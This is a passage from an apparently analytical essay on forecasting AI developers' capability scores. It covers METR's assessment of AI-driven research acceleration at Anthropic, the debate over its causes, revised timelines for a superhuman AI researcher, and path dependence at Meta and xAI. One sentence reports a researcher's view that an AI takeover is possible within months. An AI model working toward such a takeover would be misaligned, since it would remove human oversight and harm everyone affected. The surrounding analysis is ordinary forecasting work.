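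For Meta, though, a real change of pace is more plausible than random scatter alone. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly nine points below the midpoint of Meta's 2024 and 2026 scores, too far for ordinary noise of three points to explain. The own-gain forecast fails in that case too, because it assumes the old pace will last.

The same model predicts that if all developers had the same true pace and only the scatter differed, a developer's gains in successive years would have a correlation of −0.5, because the middle score is added in the first gain and subtracted in the second. The actual correlation across the seven developers is −0.46, but this estimate is imprecise with so few developers, and it is close to zero without Meta. With or without Meta, a large gain in one year did not predict a large gain in the next.

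### An average developer and a pooled forecast

The frontier's gain is an odd choice for forecasting a typical developer's progress. In the year to July 2025, the seven developers gained 14.2 points on average, while the frontier gained 17.5. Adding 14.2 to every 2025 score gives an average error of 4.6 points, lower than for either of the first two forecasts. The same seven developers gained an average of 13.2 points the next year.

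Partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of a developer's own slope and the group's, should do better still if some developers are consistently faster than others. The seven gains in the year to July 2025 have a variance of about 37. If each score is typically three points off its line, noise accounts for 3² + 3² = 18 of that. The remaining 19 or so reflects true differences between developers, so a developer's own gain gets a weight of 19/37, or roughly a half. For Meta, the pooled gain is halfway between 4.1 and 14.2, about 9.1 points, and the forecast is 142.1.

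The pooled forecast has an average error of 6.2 points, which is better than a forecast from the developer's own gain but worse than one that ignores individual records. The weight it puts on a developer's own record is based on how much the developers differed in one year. This assumes that those differences would persist, but they reversed for Meta and Anthropic. Mistral is the only clear case where a developer's own history improved the forecast.

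### Moving the cutoff by two weeks

The choice of 31 July is arbitrary, so the last column of this table shows the results with all three cutoffs moved to 14 August. The pooled forecast still weights its two components equally, and the averages again cover the seven developers with 2024 scores.

| Gain added to the 2025 score | Average error, 31 July | The same in months | Average error, 14 August |
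|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier's previous gain | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Developer's own previous gain | 7.8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Average of the seven previous gains | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Half own gain, half average | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

The frontier's gain is now only slightly better as a forecast than the developer's own gain, which is closer for four of the seven developers. Much of the change comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which raises the frontier's previous gain from 17.5 to 20.0 points and pushes the forecasts for most other developers even further above their actual gains. It also lowers OpenAI's gain in the following year from 14.2 points to 11.7.

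At the other end, Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all released stronger models in the first two weeks of August 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, raises Google DeepMind's gain over the year from 8.8 to 11.3 points. DeepSeek is the most extreme case because its V4 Flash update came out on the cutoff date, 31 July. With a cutoff one day earlier, it would have gained 7.3 points in the final year instead of 12.4.

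Developers release new models at intervals, so a score on a fixed date depends partly on how recent the last release was. Forecasts for a particular date can't avoid this. Fitting a line through several releases would be a better way to estimate the underlying pace, and the leading developers now release models often enough to allow it. The average of the seven gains does best at both cutoffs, but the two tests share most of their data, and picking the best of four methods after seeing the results tends to overstate its accuracy.

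### Scores that move afterwards

The 90% interval for the score is 128.5 to 135.0 for Llama 4 Maverick, and 152.1 to 156.6 for Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's best model in July 2026. If the two errors are independent, Meta gained 21 points, give or take four. That is precise enough to show that Meta caught up, but a difference of one or two points between forecasting methods is well within this uncertainty.

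Refits add to this by changing the scores of existing models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from 8 July, mentions seven new benchmarks that feed into the index. Muse Spark's score fell from 154.6 in Epoch AI's July table to 152.6 in September. The 2025 frontier also moved, with o3-pro's score falling from 148.7 in December 2025 to 147.5 in September 2026.

The largest revision changed the date attached to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score. Epoch AI's December table had a single row for the model, with 132.3 points and a May 2024 release date. The September table lists the May version, at 127.2, separately from a September 2024 version, at 132.7. With the December table, Google DeepMind would have led every other developer in July 2024, and its gain over the following year would have been about 14 points instead of 19. Its own-gain forecast for 2026 would have been about five points too high instead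 of ten.

The comparison omits some models because Epoch AI gives a general score only to those with results on at least four of its benchmarks. The index has no Mistral model between June 2025 and April 2026. A forecaster at the July 2025 cutoff could not have had these exact scores, because GPT-5, one of the scale's two fixed points, came out a week later.

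## Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025

Anthropic's best public ECI score rose by 13.0 points in the year to July 2025 and by 19.5 in the following year. METR, the Berkeley nonprofit that produces the time-horizon measure, has since studied this change of pace from inside the company. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and several well-known forecasters have changed their predictions for the whole field because of its findings.

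### What METR saw

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and Anthropic employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

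METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or near 3 times.

Readers can check only part of the evidence for Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. This material may not be decisive, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

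Midway through the arrangement, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities must be progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought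 more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How the same models give 1.9 and 1.4

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and has its own scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The newer rate is about 29 points a year, so the older one was about 15.

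The ratio drops to 1.4 when the fit includes models from all developers. This can happen even if Anthropic's raw results stay the same, because this kind of index estimates the benchmarks and the models together. In the ECI formula, a model's log-odds on a benchmark equal α(C − D), where α is the benchmark's steepness. The gain in capability is therefore the gain in log-odds divided by α, and the value of α depends on which models are in the fit.

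In an invented example, Anthropic releases three models a year apart. The first two took an old test and scored 27% and 50%, a gain of 1 in log-odds. The last two took a new test and scored 12% and 50%, a gain of 2. Only the middle model took both tests, so these scores can't show whether one test is steeper than the other, and the fit assumes by default that they are equally steep. If other developers' models took both tests and typically gained 1.4 in log-odds on the new test for every 1 they gained on the old one, the new test would be 1.4 times as steep.

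| Models in the fit | Capability gain, first year | Capability gain, second year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All developers | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

METR gives two possible interpretations of the real gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent gain since October 2025 only corrects for that, and 1.4 is closer to the true value. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, the other developers' scores distort the common scale, and the fit that excludes them is better.

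It is hard to choose between these from outside. But 1.4 lies below the 95% interval around 1.9, so the choice of models affects the estimate more than the statistical noise that the interval describes. Across all the analysis choices METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that the pace of progress hardly changed in October 2025.

### A new cause, or an old one arriving late

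METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The estimate does not cover the speed-up of late 2025, which METR thinks was probably influenced by factors other than AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

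The most interesting objection came from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in November 2026. It starts from the frontier trend, whose slope roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. When the frontier is split by developer, the change comes from OpenAI, which sped up, overtook the others and for a while accounted for nearly all of the frontier. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025 rather than in 2024. Their slope also roughly doubled, with a roughly straight trend before and after, and the change is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

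Two developers each sped up once, about a year apart, so the frontier has not sped up twice and is not moving at four times its old pace. People attributed OpenAI's speedup to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should need a different explanation, when it could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving later.

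This fits OpenAI's later record fairly well. OpenAI's best score in Epoch AI's table has risen by about 17 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 14 a year for its reasoning models as a group. That is at most a mild acceleration, although OpenAI's staff had strong coding agents of their own. The pace looks more like a second break if measured only from October 2025 to the following April, when the best score went from 150.3 to 161.7, or 21 points a year. But the starting point, GPT-5 Pro, was about two points below the trend, and the pace falls to about 17 when GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 that September is included.

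The idea that Anthropic largely missed the gain from reasoning until late 2025 fits its earlier record less well. If that were true, Anthropic should have progressed at roughly the older pace until then. But it gained 13.0 points in the year to July 2025, which is close to the pace of the reasoning trend and more than twice the older pace. It had also been releasing models that could reason at length since February 2025. This evidence doesn't rule the idea out, because a one-year gain is uncertain by about four points either way, and a developer can release reasoning models long before it trains them at large scale. Still, these numbers suggest that Anthropic already had part of the gain before late 2025.

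METR says one way it could be wrong is that Anthropic's historical rate may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that divides by it. This possibility is consistent with nostalgebraist's account, because a developer that was late to reasoning training would have such a history.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She works backward, asking how much AI must be helping if it is the cause.

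Capability, in her account, depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Let s be the share of past progress that came from methods, and R the factor by which AI has sped up progress overall. Methods must then improve faster by a factor of

x = 1 + (R − 1) / s

For overall progress to double in pace, methods have to improve x times as fast, where x is 3 if methods supplied half of past progress and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds, the range Cotra uses. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to the square root of each, researchers with the same compute have to work x² times as fast.

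The result depends heavily on which of METR's figures goes in. The table assumes throughout that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall speed-up | Part due to AI, R | Methods must improve faster by | Researchers must work faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2–3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.1–2.4 | 4–6 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2.4 | 3.2–3.9 | 10–15 |

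Cotra estimates a gain of 4 to 9 times, allowing for uncertainty about both the speed-up and AI's share of it. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers then need more and more help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain from internal models at about 12 times, which she finds a surprisingly good match.

This result would be more convincing if the staff's figure were measured rather than estimated, because people are not good at judging how long a task would have taken them without a tool. If 1.4 is the right speed-up, the same calculation requires a factor of only two or three. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration. It does show that this assumption is demanding, because a modest improvement in researchers' productivity could not have doubled Anthropic's pace.

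The faster progress may also have other causes. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that is redacted in METR's report, which identifies it only as a factor other than AI.

### The jump with Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, a class above its Opus models, which had been its largest. They did much better than their predecessors, so Anthropic may have made one large jump without changing its pace. As with Meta's rise, one year's gain is consistent with either a jump or a faster pace, because the old slope of 15 AECI points a year plus a jump of 14 gives the same 29 points as a slope of 29. After another year, the two predictions would differ by 14 points.

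Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone are consistent with only a jump in progress, but the internal models are not. An earlier Anthropic system card (the technical report that comes with a model) gave an estimate of about 1.7 for the speed-up, and the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. If there had been only a jump, later models should have followed a line with the old slope, but they kept moving further above it.

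dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways and came out in between. A fit that allows a jump at Mythos still needs a steeper line afterwards, 1.63 times the slope before. Starting the steeper part ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of it, raises this to 1.69. So the jump takes away some of the acceleration, but well under half of it.

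dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models carry the same dates as public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. They are probably different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, the internal data contain fewer independent points than the chart suggests, and Mowshowitz's argument rests on very few models.

The choice of models also changes the slope. Without Mythos, the Opus line since late 2025 rises 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line rises 27 to 29, so extending the Opus line for a year gives a forecast six to eight points higher. Both trends can't continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger models. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because Anthropic trains it on Mythos's output, but thinks this is only part of the explanation.

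METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although a much larger training run would be a natural explanation for a jump. dprkay finds this hard to reconcile with how far Mythos Preview is ahead of Opus 4.7. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Another is that METR's claim covers only the faster rate of progress, and extra compute did cause a one-time jump in capabilities.

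According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took far less. Even that limit is about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which makes it harder to believe that Anthropic got ahead by using more compute than everyone else on single runs. But its compute per run could still have grown quickly. A developer that went from 5 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year would have multiplied its compute by 16 and stayed under 10²⁶, and McCandlish's "most" leaves room for Mythos to be an exception.

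Compute for experiments is separate from training compute. If Anthropic's researchers could suddenly run many more experiments, their methods would improve faster even if the final training runs stayed the same size, and METR's statement about training compute would still be true.

### The year to October 2027

These explanations all roughly fit the past year because each was built to fit it, but they imply different outcomes for the next year. The table shows what each implies if its cause is the only one at work, with Anthropic's gains in AECI points.

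| Explanation | Anthropic's next yearly gain | A developer that already sped up in 2024 | A developer late to reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training, later than at OpenAI | About 29 | No second break | One break, of about two times |
| AI assistance that keeps growing | More than 29 | A second break once its own AI helps enough | A break only if its researchers have strong models to work with |
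| One jump with Mythos | About 15 | No change, unless it also makes a large step | The same |
| A jump and then a steeper slope | 27 to 29 | Depends on what made the slope steeper | The same |

The first and last rows are nearly identical for Anthropic. Whether Mythos brought a jump matters a good deal for explaining Anthropic's progress in 2026 but very little for forecasting 2027, unless the jump accounts for all of the faster progress.

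AI assistance is the only cause in the table that predicts a further change of slope at Anthropic. Cotra argues that it would produce a steady slope of 29 only if the help grew exactly as fast as ideas get harder to find. If the help grows faster than that, progress speeds up again, and she says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the help levels off, progress slows back down. dprkay already leans towards an upward-bending curve, with a speed-up of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently. The AECI data are too noisy to distinguish that curve from a single break in October 2025.

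A second break at OpenAI could also have an ordinary cause, which makes OpenAI a less clean test than it seems. It had its reasoning break in 2024, and nostalgebraist's account gives no reason to expect another. On 24 November, METR reported a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, with a kink around March 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that one should expect this from a developer that had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from around that time in much the same terms. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist that it is correct.

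A second break at OpenAI would therefore, by itself, be weak evidence for AI assistance. Breaks at several developers within a few months, including some with no backlog to work through, would be much stronger evidence.

### From Anthropic to the field

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, has already revised its forecasts without that evidence. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them sharply and named METR's report as the single biggest reason.

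They forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

The link to METR is a single number. Lifland and colleagues take the doubled pace and the 80% share and estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. (With 1.9 for the pace, the sum is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) They then feed this into some of their methods and set the results beside others:

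| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in researchers' self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

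The earliest date comes from the last method, which keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate and so treats 1.7 as an observation. With the 1.4 from the fit that includes all developers' models, the part due to AI would have been 1.3, and if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, it might be close to 1. The dates are later if the model must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because AI's help then appears to be growing more slowly than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

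Even under the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. To raise a 4% probability to 50%, the new evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The AECI chart alone isn't strong enough evidence, since late reasoning training would produce much the same chart. Most of the support has to come from what METR saw but could not publish, and from trust in its judgement. Relying on METR may be reasonable, since by Mowshowitz's account its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, but outsiders can't check unpublished evidence as they could check a trend by refitting it.

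For the date of the first superhuman researcher, extending a forecast from Anthropic to the field is easy, because only one developer has to get there. A correct forecast for Anthropic therefore sets a minimum for the frontier, and Anthropic is at the top or within a few points of it. The forecast itself assumes that the speed-up is about as large as METR thinks, that AI is the main cause, that AI's help keeps growing, and that gains on well-specified tasks carry over to research, where it is often unclear what a good answer looks like. METR calls the link between its benchmark figures and broader real-world ability uncertain. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details of that analysis are redacted.

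Forecasting other developers' progress requires knowing why Anthropic's sped up. If the cause was AI assistance, any developer with strong models of its own should benefit too. If it was late reasoning training, only developers that haven't yet had that gain can benefit. If it was hiring, the speedup hardly generalises, because experienced researchers are scarce and developers often recruit them from each other.

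An early comparison with OpenAI does not suggest that the speed-up is spreading quickly. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a nearly twofold speed-up from AI should be showing at OpenAI too, unless OpenAI is automating its research in a very different way. According to OpenAI's figures, its researchers use about ten times as many tokens as in July and produce far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. If experiments limit progress, most of that extra activity isn't yet making research faster. However, the counts don't measure the quality of the experiments, and researchers with more help choosing them might learn more from the same number.

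Other forecasters have revised their views in the same direction as the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these revisions and also lists many sceptics. One of the forecasters is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. To the extent that the revisions respond to METR's report, they do not independently confirm one another, because they rely on the same estimate for one developer over one year. If the correct figure turns out to be nearer 1.4 than 1.9, they will all have been wrong for the same reason.

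## Path dependence at Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

If an advantage like Anthropic's reinforces itself, a developer's lead or setback should last. Its past would then help predict its future even if its rivals had the same chips and money. Economists call this path dependence. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek are good test cases because each went through something drastic. Meta's flagship model failed, xAI started late and rose very fast, and US export rules cut DeepSeek off from the best chips.

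### Keyboards, urns and early leads

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. His example was the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 typewriters with his QWERTY layout in the United States, and rival designs that could not jam were coming onto the market. But touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was adapted to QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that typists already knew how to use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

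David named three ingredients of such lock-in. The parts of a system have to fit together, as keyboards and typists' habits do. The system gets cheaper or more useful as more people use it. Some of the investment is hard to reverse; for example, retraining a typist costs more than moving the keys.

He compared the process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the expected final share of red rises from a half to two-thirds. The hundredth draw changes it by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles, but it could settle at any value. In a more general version, where the returns to being ahead keep growing without limit, one colour ends up making up almost all the balls, and nobody can predict which.

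Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models buyers choosing between two technologies that both improve with use. In the payoffs Puffert gives in *Path Dependence*, each buyer's favourite is worth two points more to that buyer, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add one point to its value. Once technology A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A. If both kinds of buyer arrive equally often, the lead goes up and down like a run of coin tosses until it passes 20 in one direction. A technology that is ten adoptions ahead will win about three times in four, but a forecaster who knew only the buyers' tastes would have put its chances at one in two.

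The same reasoning can apply to companies. Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* notes that Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that such a market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start".

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both the keyboard example and the theory. By Puffert's account, they showed that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2–6% at most. They also argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome, and can coordinate, will act to avoid it. Puffert replies that foresight is poor when a technology is new. But the objection has some force for AI developers, because the management of one developer can decide to throw out its training code and start again, while thousands of typists and offices could not easily agree to switch keyboards. Much of the dispute was also about whether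 lock-in is wasteful, which David (2007), in *Path dependence*, treats as a separate matter. A forecaster doesn't need to settle that question, only whether past events have lasting effects.

### Telling path dependence from bad luck

A developer can fall behind because one training run went wrong, and then recover with the next. To separate this from path dependence, look at its gap to the frontier after the shock. A simple model is

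yearly change in gap = (g − a) − κ × gap

Here g is the frontier's slope and a is the slope that the developer could manage by its own work. κ is the rate at which it closes the gap by taking over what the leaders have already found. If the developer has the same inputs as its rivals, a is about equal to g and the first term disappears. What happens next depends on κ:

- If κ is positive, the gap shrinks, and halves every 0.69/κ years. The shock was bad luck, or at least temporary.
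- If κ is zero, the gap persists although its cause has gone.
- If κ is negative, the gap widens, for example because good researchers leave a developer that is behind.

Path dependence means one of the last two. The condition about inputs matters because unequal inputs can produce a lasting gap even if the past has no effect. If the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, a poorer developer could gain 6 on its own, and κ is 1, the gap settles at (14 − 6)/1 = 8 points, wherever the developer starts.

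It is not obvious what should count as an input, but it seems better to match developers on compute and money, and to treat staff, code and know-how as ways the past can affect later progress. If staff counted as an input, a developer that lost its best researchers after a failure would no longer have matching inputs, and the test would exclude one of the main ways a failure could have lasting effects.

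### Meta's fall and recovery

In July 2024, Llama 3.1 put Meta within about a point of the ECI frontier. A year later, after Llama 4, Meta was 14.5 points behind.

Meta intended Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, to be the flagship, but never released it. Capital Brief, citing The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that Meta had first planned to release it in April 2025, then in June, then in the autumn or later. It also reported that training problems had held the model back and that engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Fortune (2025) added that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta did not comment, and the executives' blame doesn't establish what caused the problems.

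Compute for the training run was not the problem. Lockwood's *Llama 4* lists 288 billion active parameters, more than 30 trillion training tokens and 32,000 chips. By the six-times rule, that is at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the limit that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Meta planned capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025. Compute for experiments may have been tighter. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, described Meta as going from "GPU-poor" to extremely rich in chips per researcher, which implies that its researchers had previously been short of chips.

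An earlier design choice may have contributed to Behemoth's problems. Llama 3 was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Wolfe's *Llama 4* quotes Meta's explanation that it chose this design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts family. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) explains that some of Maverick's layers send each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others, so most of the parameters are not used for any given token. DeepSeek had already trained a mixture-of-experts model successfully. Meta's sensible decision in 2024 therefore left it with less practice at the design it needed in 2025, which is the kind of delayed disadvantage David had in mind. The timing fits, but no published evidence shows that the switch caused Behemoth's problems.

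The size of the fall also depends partly on which model Meta released. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, so training it even on 30 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta's 2025 ECI score therefore came from a fairly small model and probably understates what Meta's researchers could do.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. It hired researchers for the division from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates a "ground-up overhaul" to about August 2025 and says that the company rebuilt its training software and systems from first principles. Meta released the first Muse model in April 2026, and by July its gap had fallen to 8.2 points.

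Taken at face value, a fall from 14.5 to 8.2 points in a year means a κ of 0.57, so the gap would halve about every 15 months. At the end of 2025 Meta had somewhat less computing capacity than Anthropic, by Epoch AI's estimates, so the condition about inputs roughly holds. This narrowing is the best evidence against lock-in in the three histories. But Meta achieved it by spending sums that very few developers have, and it replaced staff, leadership and code so close together that nobody can separate their effects.

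### Where Muse Wonder stood in autumn 2026

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the new class of models "brings us to the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Meta's position is less clear-cut on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

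| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Leader | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| Late October, new version (v5) | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 14 |
| November, v5 | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 21 |

The September scores come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) and its companion piece, *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more per task* (2026). The mid-October scores come from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026). The leader's v5 score in October is from Artificial Analysis (2026), and Muse Wonder's is from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).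 The last score is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

The third row differs from the second because it has the smaller of the two Wonder models and uses different tests, not because Meta got worse. Still, Muse Wonder Full seems to have lost ground too. On v5, Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top five places, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon comes next with 50. If Muse Wonder Full has an overall score on v5, it is at most 50, so its gap would have grown from two points to at least eight.

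Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by five points on the old version and leads by one on v5, so the new version did not simply widen every gap between models. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Perhaps Meta had tuned its models to the public tests more than OpenAI had. Or Meta's models may be weaker at the scientific and coding work that v5 added, although Muse Wonder Full has the highest score on one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf.

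Meta's own analysis lends some support to the first explanation, at least for the earlier Muse models. Meta compared scores on the kinds of tasks it had trained its models for with scores on unfamiliar tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than expected from the trend for Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta attributes to Wonder Full's larger base model. If Meta is right, Muse Spark 1.3 was somewhat less capable than its third place in September suggested.

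So Meta came back close to the leaders, though how close depends on the test. Some well-informed people had expected less. In spring 2026, the Second Thoughts essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) blamed Meta's record on dysfunction and leadership changes, and said there was no obvious reason to think the company would ever produce a cutting-edge general model. Within about five months, a Meta model was second on a leading index.

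### xAI's fast start

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Two years later, its Grok 4 was 0.6 points from the ECI frontier, which should not have been possible if early leads locked rivals out.

Compute explains much of xAI's rise. xAI says it had its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, running with 100,000 chips in 122 days. Grok 4's training run was the largest known. The methods for training large language models were also widely known by then, and xAI's twelve founders included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

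xAI progressed much more slowly over the following year, and by July 2026 it was 8.6 points behind. Compute does not explain this slowdown well. Although xAI's total compute capacity at the end of 2025 was only about a third of OpenAI's, Anthropic probably overtook Grok 4 with far less compute per run, which suggests that xAI had fallen behind in methods. This is uncertain because xAI has not published how much compute its later models used.

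Second Thoughts reports that xAI could not make use of Colossus 1 and was leasing it to Anthropic, and that key staff kept leaving. The lease is weaker evidence of trouble at xAI than it seems, because xAI's owner, SpaceX, may have earned more from Anthropic's rent than it expected from another Grok. The same essay notes that demand had pushed up rents even for four-year-old chips. Whatever the motive, the deal moved compute from a developer that was behind to one that was ahead. This is a form of lock-in, and it required only that xAI's rival have the revenue to pay, not that it have better technology.

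The departures could be a cause of the slowdown or a result of it. By February 2026, half of xAI's founders had left. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out, when xAI was as close to the frontier as it has ever been, so his departure can't have been a reaction to falling behind. Two others left in February 2026, when the slowdown was already visible, so the timing of their departures doesn't distinguish cause from result. There is also no record of what any of the founders who left would have contributed if they had stayed.

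Part of the contrast comes from the July cutoffs, which fell just after Grok 4 in 2025 and just before a stronger xAI model in 2026. Also, a developer picked for its best moment will usually do worse the next year.

### DeepSeek under chip controls

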